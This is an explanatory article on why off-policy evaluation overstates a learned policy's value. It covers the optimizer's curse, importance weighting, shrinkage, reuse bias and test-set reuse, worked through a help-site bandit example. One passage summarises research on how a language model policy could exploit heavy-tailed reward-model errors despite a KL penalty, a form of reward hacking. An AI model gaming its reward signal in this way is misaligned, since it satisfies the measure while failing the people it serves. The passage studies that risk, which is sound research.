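# Why test sets can overstate the value of a learned policy, and which assumptions prevent it

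## What does it mean to overestimate the value of a learned policy?

Off-policy evaluation, a part of statistics and machine learning, uses records of past decisions to estimate how well a different way of deciding would work. For example, a hospital has records of the treatments it gave and how the patients fared, and a doctor proposes a new rule for assigning treatments. Or a news site has records of the headlines it showed and the clicks it got, and an engineer has a new program for picking headlines. People work from the records because running the new rule to see the results can be expensive or impossible. *Toward Minimax Off-policy Value Estimation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2015) gives the examples of a new helicopter controller, which may crash the helicopter, and a treatment that can't be tested on patients for legal or ethical reasons.

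A computer has often learned the new rule from data, and the estimate of the rule's value is often too high. This happens for several separate reasons, and people also mean different things by "too high". A small example helps define the terms.

### A small decision problem

Suppose a software company runs a help site. When a visitor arrives with a problem, the site shows one of two articles, A or B, and then asks whether the article solved the problem. Each visit is a round. The context is what the site knows before choosing an article, such as whether the visitor uses a phone or a computer. The action is the article it shows, and the reward is 1 if the visitor answers yes and 0 if not. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) study this setting, which is called a contextual bandit. In each round, the decision maker sees a context, takes one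 action, and observes only that action's reward.

A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, from what is known in a round. "Always B" is a policy, and so is "B for phones, A for computers". The value of a policy is the average reward the site would earn if it actually followed the policy in the rounds that matter. Write $x$ for the context, $a$ for the action, $r$ for the reward and $\pi(a\mid x)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ gives to action $a$ in context $x$. Then the value is

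$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[\,r\mid x,a\,].$$

We usually want to know how a policy will perform in future rounds, but the records come from past ones. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, stress that an estimate from records measures what would have happened at the time. It predicts future performance only if the visitors and their problems stay the same.

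Suppose article B solves the problem for 60% of visitors and article A for 50%. The policy "always B" then has a value of 0.6, and "always A" has a value of 0.5. The site's operators don't know these numbers, but they have a log of ten past rounds. In each round, a random number generator picked A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. This rule is the logging policy, and the probability it gave to the recorded action is the round's propensity. B was picked in two rounds, and both visitors said it solved their problem. A was picked in the other eight, and four visitors said it solved theirs.

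The site now has two candidate policies, "always A" and "always B", and will choose between them by their estimated values. The ten rounds are its test set, meaning the rounds whose records it uses to judge a policy.

### Why a policy is harder to score than a classifier

The test set for a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs holds the right answer for every photograph, so anyone can use it to score any such program, including one written years later. The help site's log lacks some of the answers needed to do this, because eight visitors saw article A and nobody will ever find out what they would have said about B.

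Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that in ordinary supervised learning the loss is known for every prediction the program might make, while a log holds feedback only for the actions the old system took. They call such a log biased, because the actions the old system favoured fill most of it, and incomplete, because it has no feedback on actions the system didn't take. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) calls evaluation in this setting "frustratingly difficult".

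Holding back some of the rounds for testing, the standard remedy for a classifier, does not help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) points out that a held-out test set gives the accuracy of a prediction model directly but cannot do the same for the value of a policy, because the held-out rounds, like all the others, lack the rewards of the actions that were not taken. Evaluating the policy therefore requires either a correction for how often the logging policy took each action or a guess at the missing rewards.

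### The importance-weighted average

The correction works by counting some rounds more than others. Let $x_i$, $a_i$ and $r_i$ be the context, action and reward of round $i$, let $n$ be the number of rounds, and let $\mu(a_i\mid x_i)$ be the propensity. The estimate is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IW}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i .$$

The fraction, called the importance weight, is the probability that the judged policy takes the recorded action, divided by that action's propensity. Another name for the method is inverse propensity scoring. For "always B", a round with article A has weight 0 because that policy never shows A. A round with B has weight 1/0.2 = 5. Roughly, each B round represents itself and four others in which the site could have shown B but did not.

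So "always B" scores (5 + 5)/10 = 1.0, and "always A" scores 4 × 1.25/10 = 0.5, which happens to equal its true value. The site is right to pick "always B", but it expects to satisfy every visitor, and four in ten will leave with their problem unsolved.

The estimator is still right on average. B comes up with probability 0.2, the visitor then says yes with probability 0.6, and such a round contributes 5, so the average contribution per round is 0.2 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.6. In general, the logging policy takes action $a$ in context $x$ with probability $\mu(a\mid x)$, and the estimator weights the reward by $\pi(a\mid x)/\mu(a\mid x)$. The propensities cancel, leaving $\pi(a\mid x)$ times the mean reward, and these terms add up to the judged policy's value. This requires correct propensities and overlap, which means that the logging policy sometimes took every action the judged policy would take.

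An estimator that is right on average can still be far off on a single log of ten rounds. If the site collected many such logs, "always B" would score 0 in about 28% of them, 0.5 in 38%, 1.0 in 23% and 1.5 or more in 11%. Scores can only be multiples of 0.5, so no log of this size gives the true value of 0.6, and the scores of 1.5 or more are above the highest possible reward. Li and colleagues derive an exact formula for this estimator's mean squared error, which gives a typical error of about 0.51 in this example.

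### The outcome-model average

The other approach fills the gaps. An outcome model is a fitted function $\hat r(x,a)$ that predicts the reward of an action, including actions not taken. The estimate is the average of its predictions for the actions the judged policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{OM}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

Dudík and colleagues call this the direct method. The simplest outcome model ignores the context and predicts each article's average observed reward. That average is 1.0 for B, so "always B" again scores 1.0. Li and colleagues show that this simple version equals the importance-weighted average when each action's observed frequency replaces its propensity. The two scores match here because B appeared in exactly 20% of the rounds, the same as its propensity.

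In about 11% of repeated logs, B never appears and the model has nothing to average. If it fills in 0, as in the version that Li and colleagues study, the average score across logs is about 0.54 instead of 0.6. This error shrinks quickly as the log grows.

Richer models use the context and avoid the division by small probabilities that makes importance-weighted scores vary widely. But people usually fit these models without considering the policy being evaluated. As Dudík and colleagues observe, the predictions may be good where the logging policy acted most often and poor in the areas that matter for evaluating the new policy. Both estimators are still in use, and *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) includes them among its experimental baselines.

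### Two parts of the error

A policy worth 0.6 can score too high for quite different reasons. Suppose the help site scores its policies with an outcome model from an earlier month, when the site showed B only to visitors on computers. B solves the problem for 90% of those visitors but only 30% of visitors on phones, and the two groups are equally large, so the overall rate is 60%. The model doesn't include the device, so it predicts 0.9 for B for every visitor. "Always B" therefore scores 0.9 on any test set, however large.

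Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy the site chose, $\hat V(\hat\pi)$ for its score, and $S(\hat\pi)$ for the score that this policy would get on average on fresh test data of the same kind. The error then splits in two:

$$\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\pi)-S(\hat\pi)}_{\text{selection error}}+\underbrace{S(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{persistent bias}} .$$

If the site chose a policy before seeing the log, the difference between the policy's score and its expected score is chance error, which averages zero. If the site chose the policy because of its score, the difference is selection error. High scores are partly luck, so the chosen policy's score tends to exceed its expected score. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Persistent bias does not depend on whether the policy was selected.

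| "Always B" | Importance-weighted average | Old outcome model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the ten rounds | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Expected score on fresh test data | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Value | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Selection error | 0.4 | 0 |
| Persistent bias | 0 | 0.3 |

More data of the same kind shrinks only the selection error. With 1,000 rounds instead of ten, the typical chance error of the importance-weighted score falls from 0.51 to 0.05, so choosing the policy with the highest score inflates that score only slightly. The 0.3 in the right-hand column does not change. Agarwal and Kakade give a similar example of fitting a straight line to rewards that follow a curve. Refitting on a larger log does not remove the bias, because no straight line matches the curve. Bastani and colleagues likewise distinguish errors caused by using the same data twice from biased predictions that remain even with an infinitely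 large dataset.

Importance weighting can produce persistent bias. If the site had recorded B's propensity as 0.1 when it was really 0.2, every B round would count ten times instead of five, and "always B" would score 1.2 on average, no matter how long the log was.

There is one more ambiguity in the word "overestimate", which concerns the yardstick. The split above compares the score with the value of the policy the site chose. One can also compare it with the value of the best candidate. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, keep the two apart and connect them through regret, the amount lost by not choosing the best option:

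$$\text{(score − value of chosen)}-\text{(score − value of best)}=\text{regret}.$$

In a different log, six of the eight visitors who saw A said yes, as did one of the two who saw B. "Always A" is then chosen because it scores 0.75 against 0.5 for "always B". Its score is 0.25 above its own value of 0.5 and 0.15 above the value of "always B", which is 0.6. The difference between the two values, 0.1, is the regret. Berman and colleagues find in simulations that the best method depends on which of these quantities one cares about. When the true differences between treatments were small, picking the winner by raw averages was best for regret, but those averages predicted the winner's value poorly. Overestimation here will mean the score minus the value of the chosen policy, because somebody will rely on the score to predict that value.

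### Four guarantees that sound alike

The importance-weighted average is provably right on average for a policy fixed in advance, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\pi)]=V(\pi)$ for each $\pi$ that does not depend on the log. The proof does not cover a policy learned from that log. In *A Practical Guide of Off-Policy Evaluation for Bandit Problems*, Kato, Abe and colleagues (2020) list the policy's independence from the log among the conditions of the standard estimators, and note that real applications often break it because people build the policy from the same data.

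Being right on average for the policy chosen is a stronger property. Suppose the site adopts "always B" only if it scores at least 1.0. About a third of all logs clear that bar. Among those logs the average score is 1.2, twice the value, and there is not a single one in which the score is not too high. All the while the estimator remains right on average over all logs, including the ones in which the site did not adopt the policy and nobody looked at the score again. What the site needs is

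$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\,\big|\,\hat\pi=\pi\big]=0$$

for each policy $\pi$ it might choose. *MUSE* (2025), a work on experiments with several treatments, imposes this condition on its estimates of the winning treatment's effect. A weaker version drops the conditioning and averages over all possible choices. It can hold even when the score is too high whenever one policy wins and too low whenever another does, which is little comfort to someone who has just adopted the overrated one.

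A guarantee that holds on average does not protect against a single bad log. A safe lower bound limits that risk. It is a number $L$, computed from the data, such that $L\le V(\pi)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a small $\delta$ such as 0.05. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds such bounds from importance-weighted rewards. The simplest method it considers subtracts $b\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ from the score, where $b$ is the most that one round can contribute. For "always B", $b$ is 5, so at 95% confidence the method subtracts 1.94. The resulting lower bound is −0.94, which adds nothing to what the site already knew. With 1,000 rounds and a score of 0.6, the bound would be 0.41. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a bound of this type as a safety certificate and warns against reading it as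 a symmetric standard error. $L$ exceeds $V(\pi)$ with probability at most $\delta$, but it may lie far below $V(\pi)$.

A bound that holds for a policy fixed in advance can also fail for the one chosen. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated an analyst who picks the candidate with the highest measurement and reports the usual two-sided 90% interval for it. When the candidates did not really differ, the interval contained the winner's true mean in less than 1% of the simulated datasets. Wider intervals, meant to hold for all candidates at once, solve this on average over all choices. But in a simulation with one truly better candidate, these intervals contained the winner's true mean in 98% of all datasets and in only about 81% of those where a wrong candidate won. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that the stated probability should hold given which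 candidate was chosen, though they grant that this requirement can be so strict that almost nothing useful remains.

The remaining guarantee comes from decision theory and concerns a decision maker who keeps choosing, round after round. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that in each round $t$ takes an action, states an estimate $e_t$ of the reward, and then receives the reward $r_t$. The agent does not overestimate, on average in the long run, if

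$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)$$

has a limit of at most zero, or at least ends up below every positive number and stays there, as the number of rounds $T$ grows. Rewards of actions not taken play no part in this, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave them undefined. There is no probability $\delta$ either, and no promise about any particular round.

The condition is very weak on its own. An agent on the help site could show article A to everybody and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1. In the long run, its estimates and its rewards both average 0.5, so it passes. Yet every estimate is off by 0.5 from the value of showing A, and the agent never learns that B is better. Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar example, with bets on the digits of π, to explain why they add a further requirement. If a rule's promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's own estimates, the agent may keep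 rejecting the rule only if it has tried the rule's recommendations and found that the actual rewards fall short.

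## Why does choosing the best-scoring policy inflate its score?

Selection error appears even when every candidate's score is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and proved that it occurs whenever someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. They built on Harrison and March (1984), who studied "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a decision yields and what the decision maker expected.

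### The proof

Suppose there are $k$ candidate policies, and each one's score is right on average. Let $\hat\pi$ be the candidate with the highest score and $\pi^*$ the one with the highest value. The site can see which policy is $\hat\pi$ but doesn't know which is $\pi^*$. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out in a few lines, comes down to this chain:

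$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\hat\pi)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\pi^*)]\;=\;V(\pi^*)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[V(\hat\pi)].$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score on every log, so it never scores below $\pi^*$. The equality holds because $\pi^*$ does not depend on the log and its score is right on average. The last inequality holds because no candidate has a higher value than $\pi^*$.

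For the help site, the higher of the two scores averages 0.79 across all possible ten-round logs. The best value is 0.60. If the site breaks ties with a coin toss, it picks "always A" in almost half of the logs, so the policy it picks is worth only 0.55 on average. The average inflation is therefore 0.79 − 0.55 = 0.24.

The two ends of the chain are equal only if the best policy gets the top score on every log (possibly in a tie) and the site always picks a policy with the highest value. If a worse candidate is picked on even one log in a hundred, the inflation is above zero. It is also above zero when all candidates are equally good but their errors differ, because the site picks the policy with the most favorable error, even though no choice would be wrong.

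The proof doesn't require normal or independent errors. It requires only the score of $\pi^*$ to be right on average, so scoring the poor candidates too low would not remove the inflation. If the scores have persistent bias, the same argument works with each policy's expected score on fresh data in place of its value.

### How large the inflation is

Suppose the site tries ten policies that are all worth 0.50, each on its own 100 visitors. Each score is an average of 100 yes-or-no answers, so its error is roughly normal, with a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.05. The top score is below 0.50 only if all ten scores are, which happens about once in 1,024 trials. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the expected winning score is 0.50 + 1.54 × 0.05 = 0.577, which is 0.077 more than the site gets when it adopts the winning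 policy.

| Candidates, all worth 0.50 | Inflation in standard errors | Expected winning score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.528 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.542 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.577 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.602 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.662 |

Smith and Winkler give the inflation for up to ten options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook's figure of about two standard errors for thirty. Each additional policy adds less than the one before. With normal errors, the average inflation from choosing among $k$ policies can't exceed $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ standard errors, whatever the policies' true values and however their errors are related. For a thousand policies, that limit is 3.7 standard errors. Four times as many visitors per policy would halve the standard error and therefore the inflation.

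Inflation is greatest when the policies' true values are equal. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but an error in the simulation made their 2006 figures too low, as they reported in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). With the values one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22. At two standard errors apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05. Differences in true value therefore reduce inflation, but more slowly than the 2006 article suggested. The old figures still appear elsewhere, for example in Ben-Haim's notes. On the help site, policies worth 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 would have an average inflation of 0.027, and the best of them would score highest 73% of the time.

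When some policies' scores are noisier than others, the amount of inflation depends on which policy wins. Suppose two policies are both worth 0.50, but one score has a standard error of 0.02 and the other 0.10. Each policy wins half the time. The winning score is too high by 0.003 on average when the more precisely measured policy wins, and by 0.078 when the other wins. Importance weighting routinely produces such differences in precision, because the score of a policy that often departs from the logging policy relies on a few heavily weighted rounds. In the ten-round logs, the standard error is 0.19 for "always A" and 0.51 for "always B". A search for high scores therefore tends to favour policies that the log has little information about.

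Picking the option with the highest estimate can also mean picking a worse one. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of coins labeled with estimates. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels include large random errors and range from 36 to 60. Anyone who takes the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds.

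Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of correlated errors with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time, because at least one estimate is too high that often. If the errors always match, the winner's estimate is too high only half the time, and the inflation averages zero. If they are always opposite, the winner's estimate is always too high. With ten normally distributed scores whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half what it would be if the errors were independent.

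Policies that take the same action for most visitors have mostly the same errors when scored on the same log. But "always A" and "always B" never take the same action, so a round that adds to one score adds nothing to the other. Their importance-weighted scores have a correlation of about −0.3, which increases the inflation from choosing the higher score.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as evidence about a policy's value instead of as the value itself. The decision maker first writes down a prior, a probability distribution for the values of policies of this kind, and a description of how accurate the scores are. Bayes' rule then gives each policy's posterior mean, its expected value given all the scores. If the prior is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and score $j$ has an independent normal error with standard error $\sigma_j$,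 the posterior mean is

$$\tilde V_j=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_j^2}\,(\hat V_j-m).$$

This formula pulls every score toward $m$, and noisier scores further. The decision maker picks the policy with the highest $\tilde V_j$ and expects it to achieve that value.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains why choosing the policy with the highest posterior mean avoids this inflation. The scores determine which policy is chosen, and given the scores, that policy's expected value is its posterior mean by definition. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every set of scores. An ordinary score doesn't guarantee this, because it is right on average for a given true value, which people don't know when they choose a policy.

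Shrinkage can also change which policy is chosen. Suppose one policy scores 0.58 with a standard error of 0.10, another scores 0.54 with a standard error of 0.02, and the prior has mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.05. The posterior means are 0.516 and 0.534, so the second policy is chosen. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that, under a correct prior, choosing by posterior mean yields at least as much value on average as choosing by raw score. If all the scores have the same standard error and all the policies have the same prior, shrinkage changes the estimated values but not their order.

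All of this assumes that the prior matches the actual distribution of values. Suppose the site has ten policies whose values are normally distributed around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each score has a standard error of 0.05. On average, the best-scoring policy has a score of 0.609 and a true value of 0.554.

| Prior used (mean, standard deviation) | Winner's shrunken score | Error |
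|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.05 (correct) | 0.554 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.10 | 0.587 | +0.033 |
| 0.50, 0.025 | 0.522 | −0.033 |
| 0.60, 0.05 | 0.604 | +0.050 |

A very wide prior barely changes the scores, so it leaves nearly all the inflation in place. The proof still holds, but it applies only if the true values are spread as widely as the prior assumes, and then the best policy would almost always score highest anyway. People who know little tend to choose wide priors, so some inflation usually remains.

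One response is to learn the prior from the scores themselves. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which shrinks the scores toward a mixture of a general prior mean and the scores' own average. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) uses a hierarchical prior with a separate factor for each experiment, so the amount of shrinkage can differ between experiments. These methods still require assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

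Ben-Haim objects that the decision maker has to get these distributions from somewhere, and proposes a method that needs none. The decision maker sets a required value $q$ and picks the policy that can tolerate the largest error and still reach it, which is the policy with the highest $(\hat V_j-q)/\sigma_j$. In the example with scores of 0.58 and 0.54, the method picks the second policy if $q$ is 0.50 and the first if $q$ is above 0.53. The method does not estimate the chosen policy's value, so anyone who needs an estimate still has only the inflated score.

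### When the errors have heavy tails

With normal errors, a higher score is always some evidence of a higher value. In the last example, each extra 0.01 of score raises the expected value by 0.005, even for extreme scores. So the site is right to look for high scores, as long as it doesn't treat them as accurate estimates of value.

This can fail when large errors are more common. Suppose the policies' values are normally distributed around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the scores are exact except that a recording fault adds 0.5 to one score in a thousand. Among policies that score at least 0.60, about 4% have the fault, and the average value is 0.61. Among those that score at least 0.75, nearly all have it, because a policy worth 0.75 is far rarer than a fault. Their average value is 0.50, the same as the average over all policies. The shrinkage formula for normal errors doesn't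 correct this. With equal prior and error spreads, it estimates 0.75 for a policy whose faulty score is 1.0 and whose true value is 0.50.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. It writes the score as the value plus an independent error, and studies the average value of the options scoring above a threshold as the threshold rises without limit. How this average behaves depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how fast the probability of very large errors falls. An error is heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential function.

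Suppose the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the values have a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the average value of the options scoring above it then falls back to the average value of all options, because an extreme score almost always comes from one huge error. If the error's tail is light enough, as with normal errors, and the values have no upper limit, the average value of the options above the threshold grows without limit. On the help site no value can exceed 1, but with normal errors this average would still approach the best value available.

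Kwa and colleagues study this because developers train language models to score highly on a reward model, a learned function that imitates human ratings. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty may not help if the reward is heavy-tailed. A policy could act like the original model almost always and, with a tiny probability $c/t$, produce an output with a reward of at least $t$. This adds about $c$ to its average reward, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

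Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models of that time, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-reward text found only small gains, which required a large KL divergence. This is some evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but the researchers measured the rewards, not the errors in them. They also say that the independence assumption behind their favourable results seems not to hold in practice. However, they grant that training may never find the bad policies, and that a bounded reward rules them out.

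A bound on the score helps less when the bound is large. In an importance-weighted score, a satisfied visitor who saw an article with a propensity of 0.001 counts 1,000 times. Although the score is bounded, its errors on a short log can therefore behave much like heavy-tailed ones.

### When the same data train and score a policy

A learning program usually searches a huge set of policies, often with the same records later used to score the winner. *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ying, Hao and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting error reuse bias. The paper studies importance-weighted scores with correct propensities, so the score of any policy fixed in advance is right on average.

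Their first theorem covers a program that finds the policy with the highest score on its log. Let $D$ be the log, $\hat\pi_D$ the policy learned from it, and $D'$ a fresh log of the same kind. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,V(\hat\pi_D)=\mathbb{E}\,\hat V_{D'}(\hat\pi_D)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\hat V_{D'}(\hat\pi_{D'})=\mathbb{E}\,\hat V_D(\hat\pi_D).$$

The first equality holds because the score of $\hat\pi_D$ on the fresh log $D'$ is correct on average. The inequality holds because no candidate policy scores higher on $D'$ than $\hat\pi_{D'}$. The last equality holds because $D$ and $D'$ have the same distribution. The two sides are equal only if the same policy would score highest on every log.

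Most programs don't find the top scorer and instead improve a policy in small steps. The second theorem shows that one step is enough. Let $\theta$ be the policy's adjustable parameters, chosen without the log, and let $g$ be the gradient of the score, the direction in which the score rises fastest. After a step of size $\alpha$ along $g$, the expected inflation is

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2-\lVert\mathbb{E}g\rVert^2\right)+O(\alpha^2).$$

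The term in brackets is the variance of the gradient, which is positive unless the gradient is the same on every log. The inflation is therefore positive for a small enough step. The step follows both the real differences between actions and the chance errors in the log, but only the real differences improve the value.

For example, suppose the help site starts by showing B to half its visitors, and let $\theta$ be the probability of showing B. The gradient is the score of "always B" minus the score of "always A". Its mean is 0.1 and, for ten-round logs, its variance is 0.36. The expected score and expected value both start at 0.55. With $\alpha=0.1$, one step raises the expected score to 0.587 but the expected value only to 0.551, an inflation of 0.036. With 1,000 rounds, the expected value still rises by 0.001, but the inflation falls to about 0.0004.

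Ying and colleagues prove in their third theorem that the expected score can be arbitrarily large while the expected value is arbitrarily close to zero. Their proof uses a problem with a huge number of actions. Suppose there are ten million actions, of which 1,000 always give a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, and the log holds ten rounds with random actions. In 99.9% of logs, no action earns a reward, so the program keeps its random policy, which has a score of 0 and a value of 0.0001. In the other 0.1%, the program finds a rewarded action and always takes it. This policy has a score of a million and a value of 1. The average score is about 1,000 and the average value is 0.0011.

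That is weaker than it sounds, because on the logs with the enormous score the program has found an optimal policy. With a small change to the example, the same log can give a high score to a policy with a low value. Suppose a million actions each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, one more action always gives that reward, and the log holds 100 rounds with actions chosen at random. In about 63% of logs, some action earns a reward, and the policy of always taking that action scores 10,000. That action is almost always one of the million ordinary ones, so the policy's true value is 0.01.

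More data reduces reuse bias if the set of policies is limited. For a finite set, Ying and colleagues give a bound on the error that shrinks with the square root of the number of records and grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. But for an unlimited set, they construct an example in which the error stays at 1 however many records there are.

The same thing could happen on the help site if no two visitors had the same context. Suppose the site showed A and B with equal probability, and each article solved the visitor's problem half the time. A policy could memorise the log, choosing the article that was shown for each visitor who said yes and the other article for each who said no. It would score about 1.0 on a log of any length, but its value for new visitors would be 0.5.

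Ying and colleagues also measured reuse bias in 2022, in small simulated grid worlds where an agent learned from 30 to 50 stored attempts. With 30 attempts, the average inflation was 0.57 times the policy's value in a 5-by-5 grid and 19 times in a 16-by-16 grid. In the larger grid, it rose to 81 times with 40 attempts and fell to 13 times with 50, so the measurements were unstable with so few attempts. Adding a penalty for importance weights far from 1 on the stored attempts brought the inflation in the larger grid below 0.5 times the value at all three sample sizes. The penalty keeps the learned policy close to the logging policy on those attempts, which limits how much errors in them can inflate its score.

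### A maximum inside the estimate

Even a single policy's value can be inflated if estimating it involves choosing the best of several estimates. Guo, Jordan and Zhou (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response*, consider a company that offers workers bonuses and then assigns them to jobs at the lowest total cost. To judge a bonus policy, the company estimates the cost of each possible assignment and takes the minimum. Even if every estimate is right on average, the minimum tends to be too low, so the policy looks cheaper than it is.

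Q-learning, a method for learning decisions that follow one another, has the same problem at every step. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ toward

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. If $s'$ offers ten actions that are all worth 0.50, with independent standard errors of 0.05, the maximum averages 0.577. The update then passes this inflation back to the earlier situation, whose own estimate feeds into those before it.

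Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning, published in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, learned from different data. When it updates $Q^A$, it uses $Q^A$ to pick the best next action but takes that action's value from $Q^B$:

$$r+\gamma\,Q^B\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q^A(s',a')\big).$$

Updates to $Q^B$ reverse the roles. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* recounts that van Hasselt found in experiments that this method converged faster than ordinary Q-learning, and that he, Guez and Silver extended it to deep neural networks in 2016.

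If the two sets of estimates are independent and right on average, $Q^B$ gives a value that is right on average for the action chosen using $Q^A$. But Q-learning needs the value of the best action, and the chosen action is sometimes worse. The double estimate is therefore too low on average unless the chosen action always has the highest value. With three actions worth 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 and standard errors of 0.05, the ordinary maximum averages 0.56 and the double estimate 0.53, while the best action is worth 0.55.

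## Does a separate test set remove the inflation?

A separate test set does remove selection error, provided that nobody uses it to choose the policy. Suppose the help site splits its log at random into two parts. A program learns a policy $\hat\pi$ from the training rounds, and the site scores that one policy on the test rounds. Given the training rounds, $\hat\pi$ is a fixed rule like "always B", and the test rounds had no influence on it. An estimator that is right on average for every fixed policy is therefore right on average for $\hat\pi$ too:

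$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\text{test}}(\hat\pi)\,\big|\,\text{training rounds}\big]=V(\hat\pi).$$

This holds no matter how many policies the program tried on the training rounds. On 10,000 new visitors, even the policy that memorised its log would score close to its value of 0.5.

The argument requires that the test rounds be independent of everything used to choose the policy, and that the estimator be right on average for a fixed policy. The old outcome model that gave "always B" a score of 0.9 fails the second condition, and splitting the data does not fix that. The concern here is the first condition, independence, which people often violate without noticing.

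### Counting the candidates

When the site scores several policies on the test rounds and keeps the best one, its choice of policy is no longer independent of those rounds. If the site listed the candidates beforehand, it can still limit the inflation by accounting for how many there were.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the test records show how each visitor would have answered for both articles, so that a policy's score is a plain average of rewards between 0 and 1. For one policy fixed in advance, the simple lower bound from Thomas and colleagues then subtracts $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ from the score. With $k$ policies, the probability that at least one such bound fails is at most $k$ times as large, so the site replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/k$ and the margin becomes

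$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test rounds and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.012 for one policy, 0.022 for the best of 1,000 and 0.029 for the best of a million. *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (Saito and Nomura, 2024) proves a bound of this form for logged data, assuming each round contributes between 0 and 1 to the score. One round can contribute up to 5 to the importance-weighted score of "always B", so the margin grows to 0.061 for one policy and 0.111 for the best of 1,000.

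### When each policy depends on earlier scores

The count $k$ has to include every policy the site might have scored, not only those it did score. The two counts are the same if the list of policies was drawn up in advance, but they can differ greatly if someone builds another policy after seeing the scores.

Suppose that for each visitor, exactly one of articles A and B would help, both are equally likely to be the right one, and nothing the site knows about the visitor helps predict which. Every policy then has a true value of 0.50. An analyst creates 1,000 policies by assigning an article at random to every possible visitor, and scores them on the 10,000 test rounds. Each score has a standard error of 0.005. The highest is about 0.516, which is 0.016 above the true value and within the margin of 0.022.

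The analyst then takes each policy that scored below 0.50, swaps its A's and B's, and combines all 1,000 policies by majority vote. After the swaps, each policy is right for about 50.4% of the test visitors, and the vote is right for about 60% of them. For new visitors the vote is still right only half the time, so its test score is too high by 0.10, more than four times the margin. With $k$ random policies and $n$ test visitors, the vote scores about $\Phi\big(\sqrt{2k/(\pi n)}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $\pi \approx 3.14$. With 10,000 random policies, the score would be 0.79.

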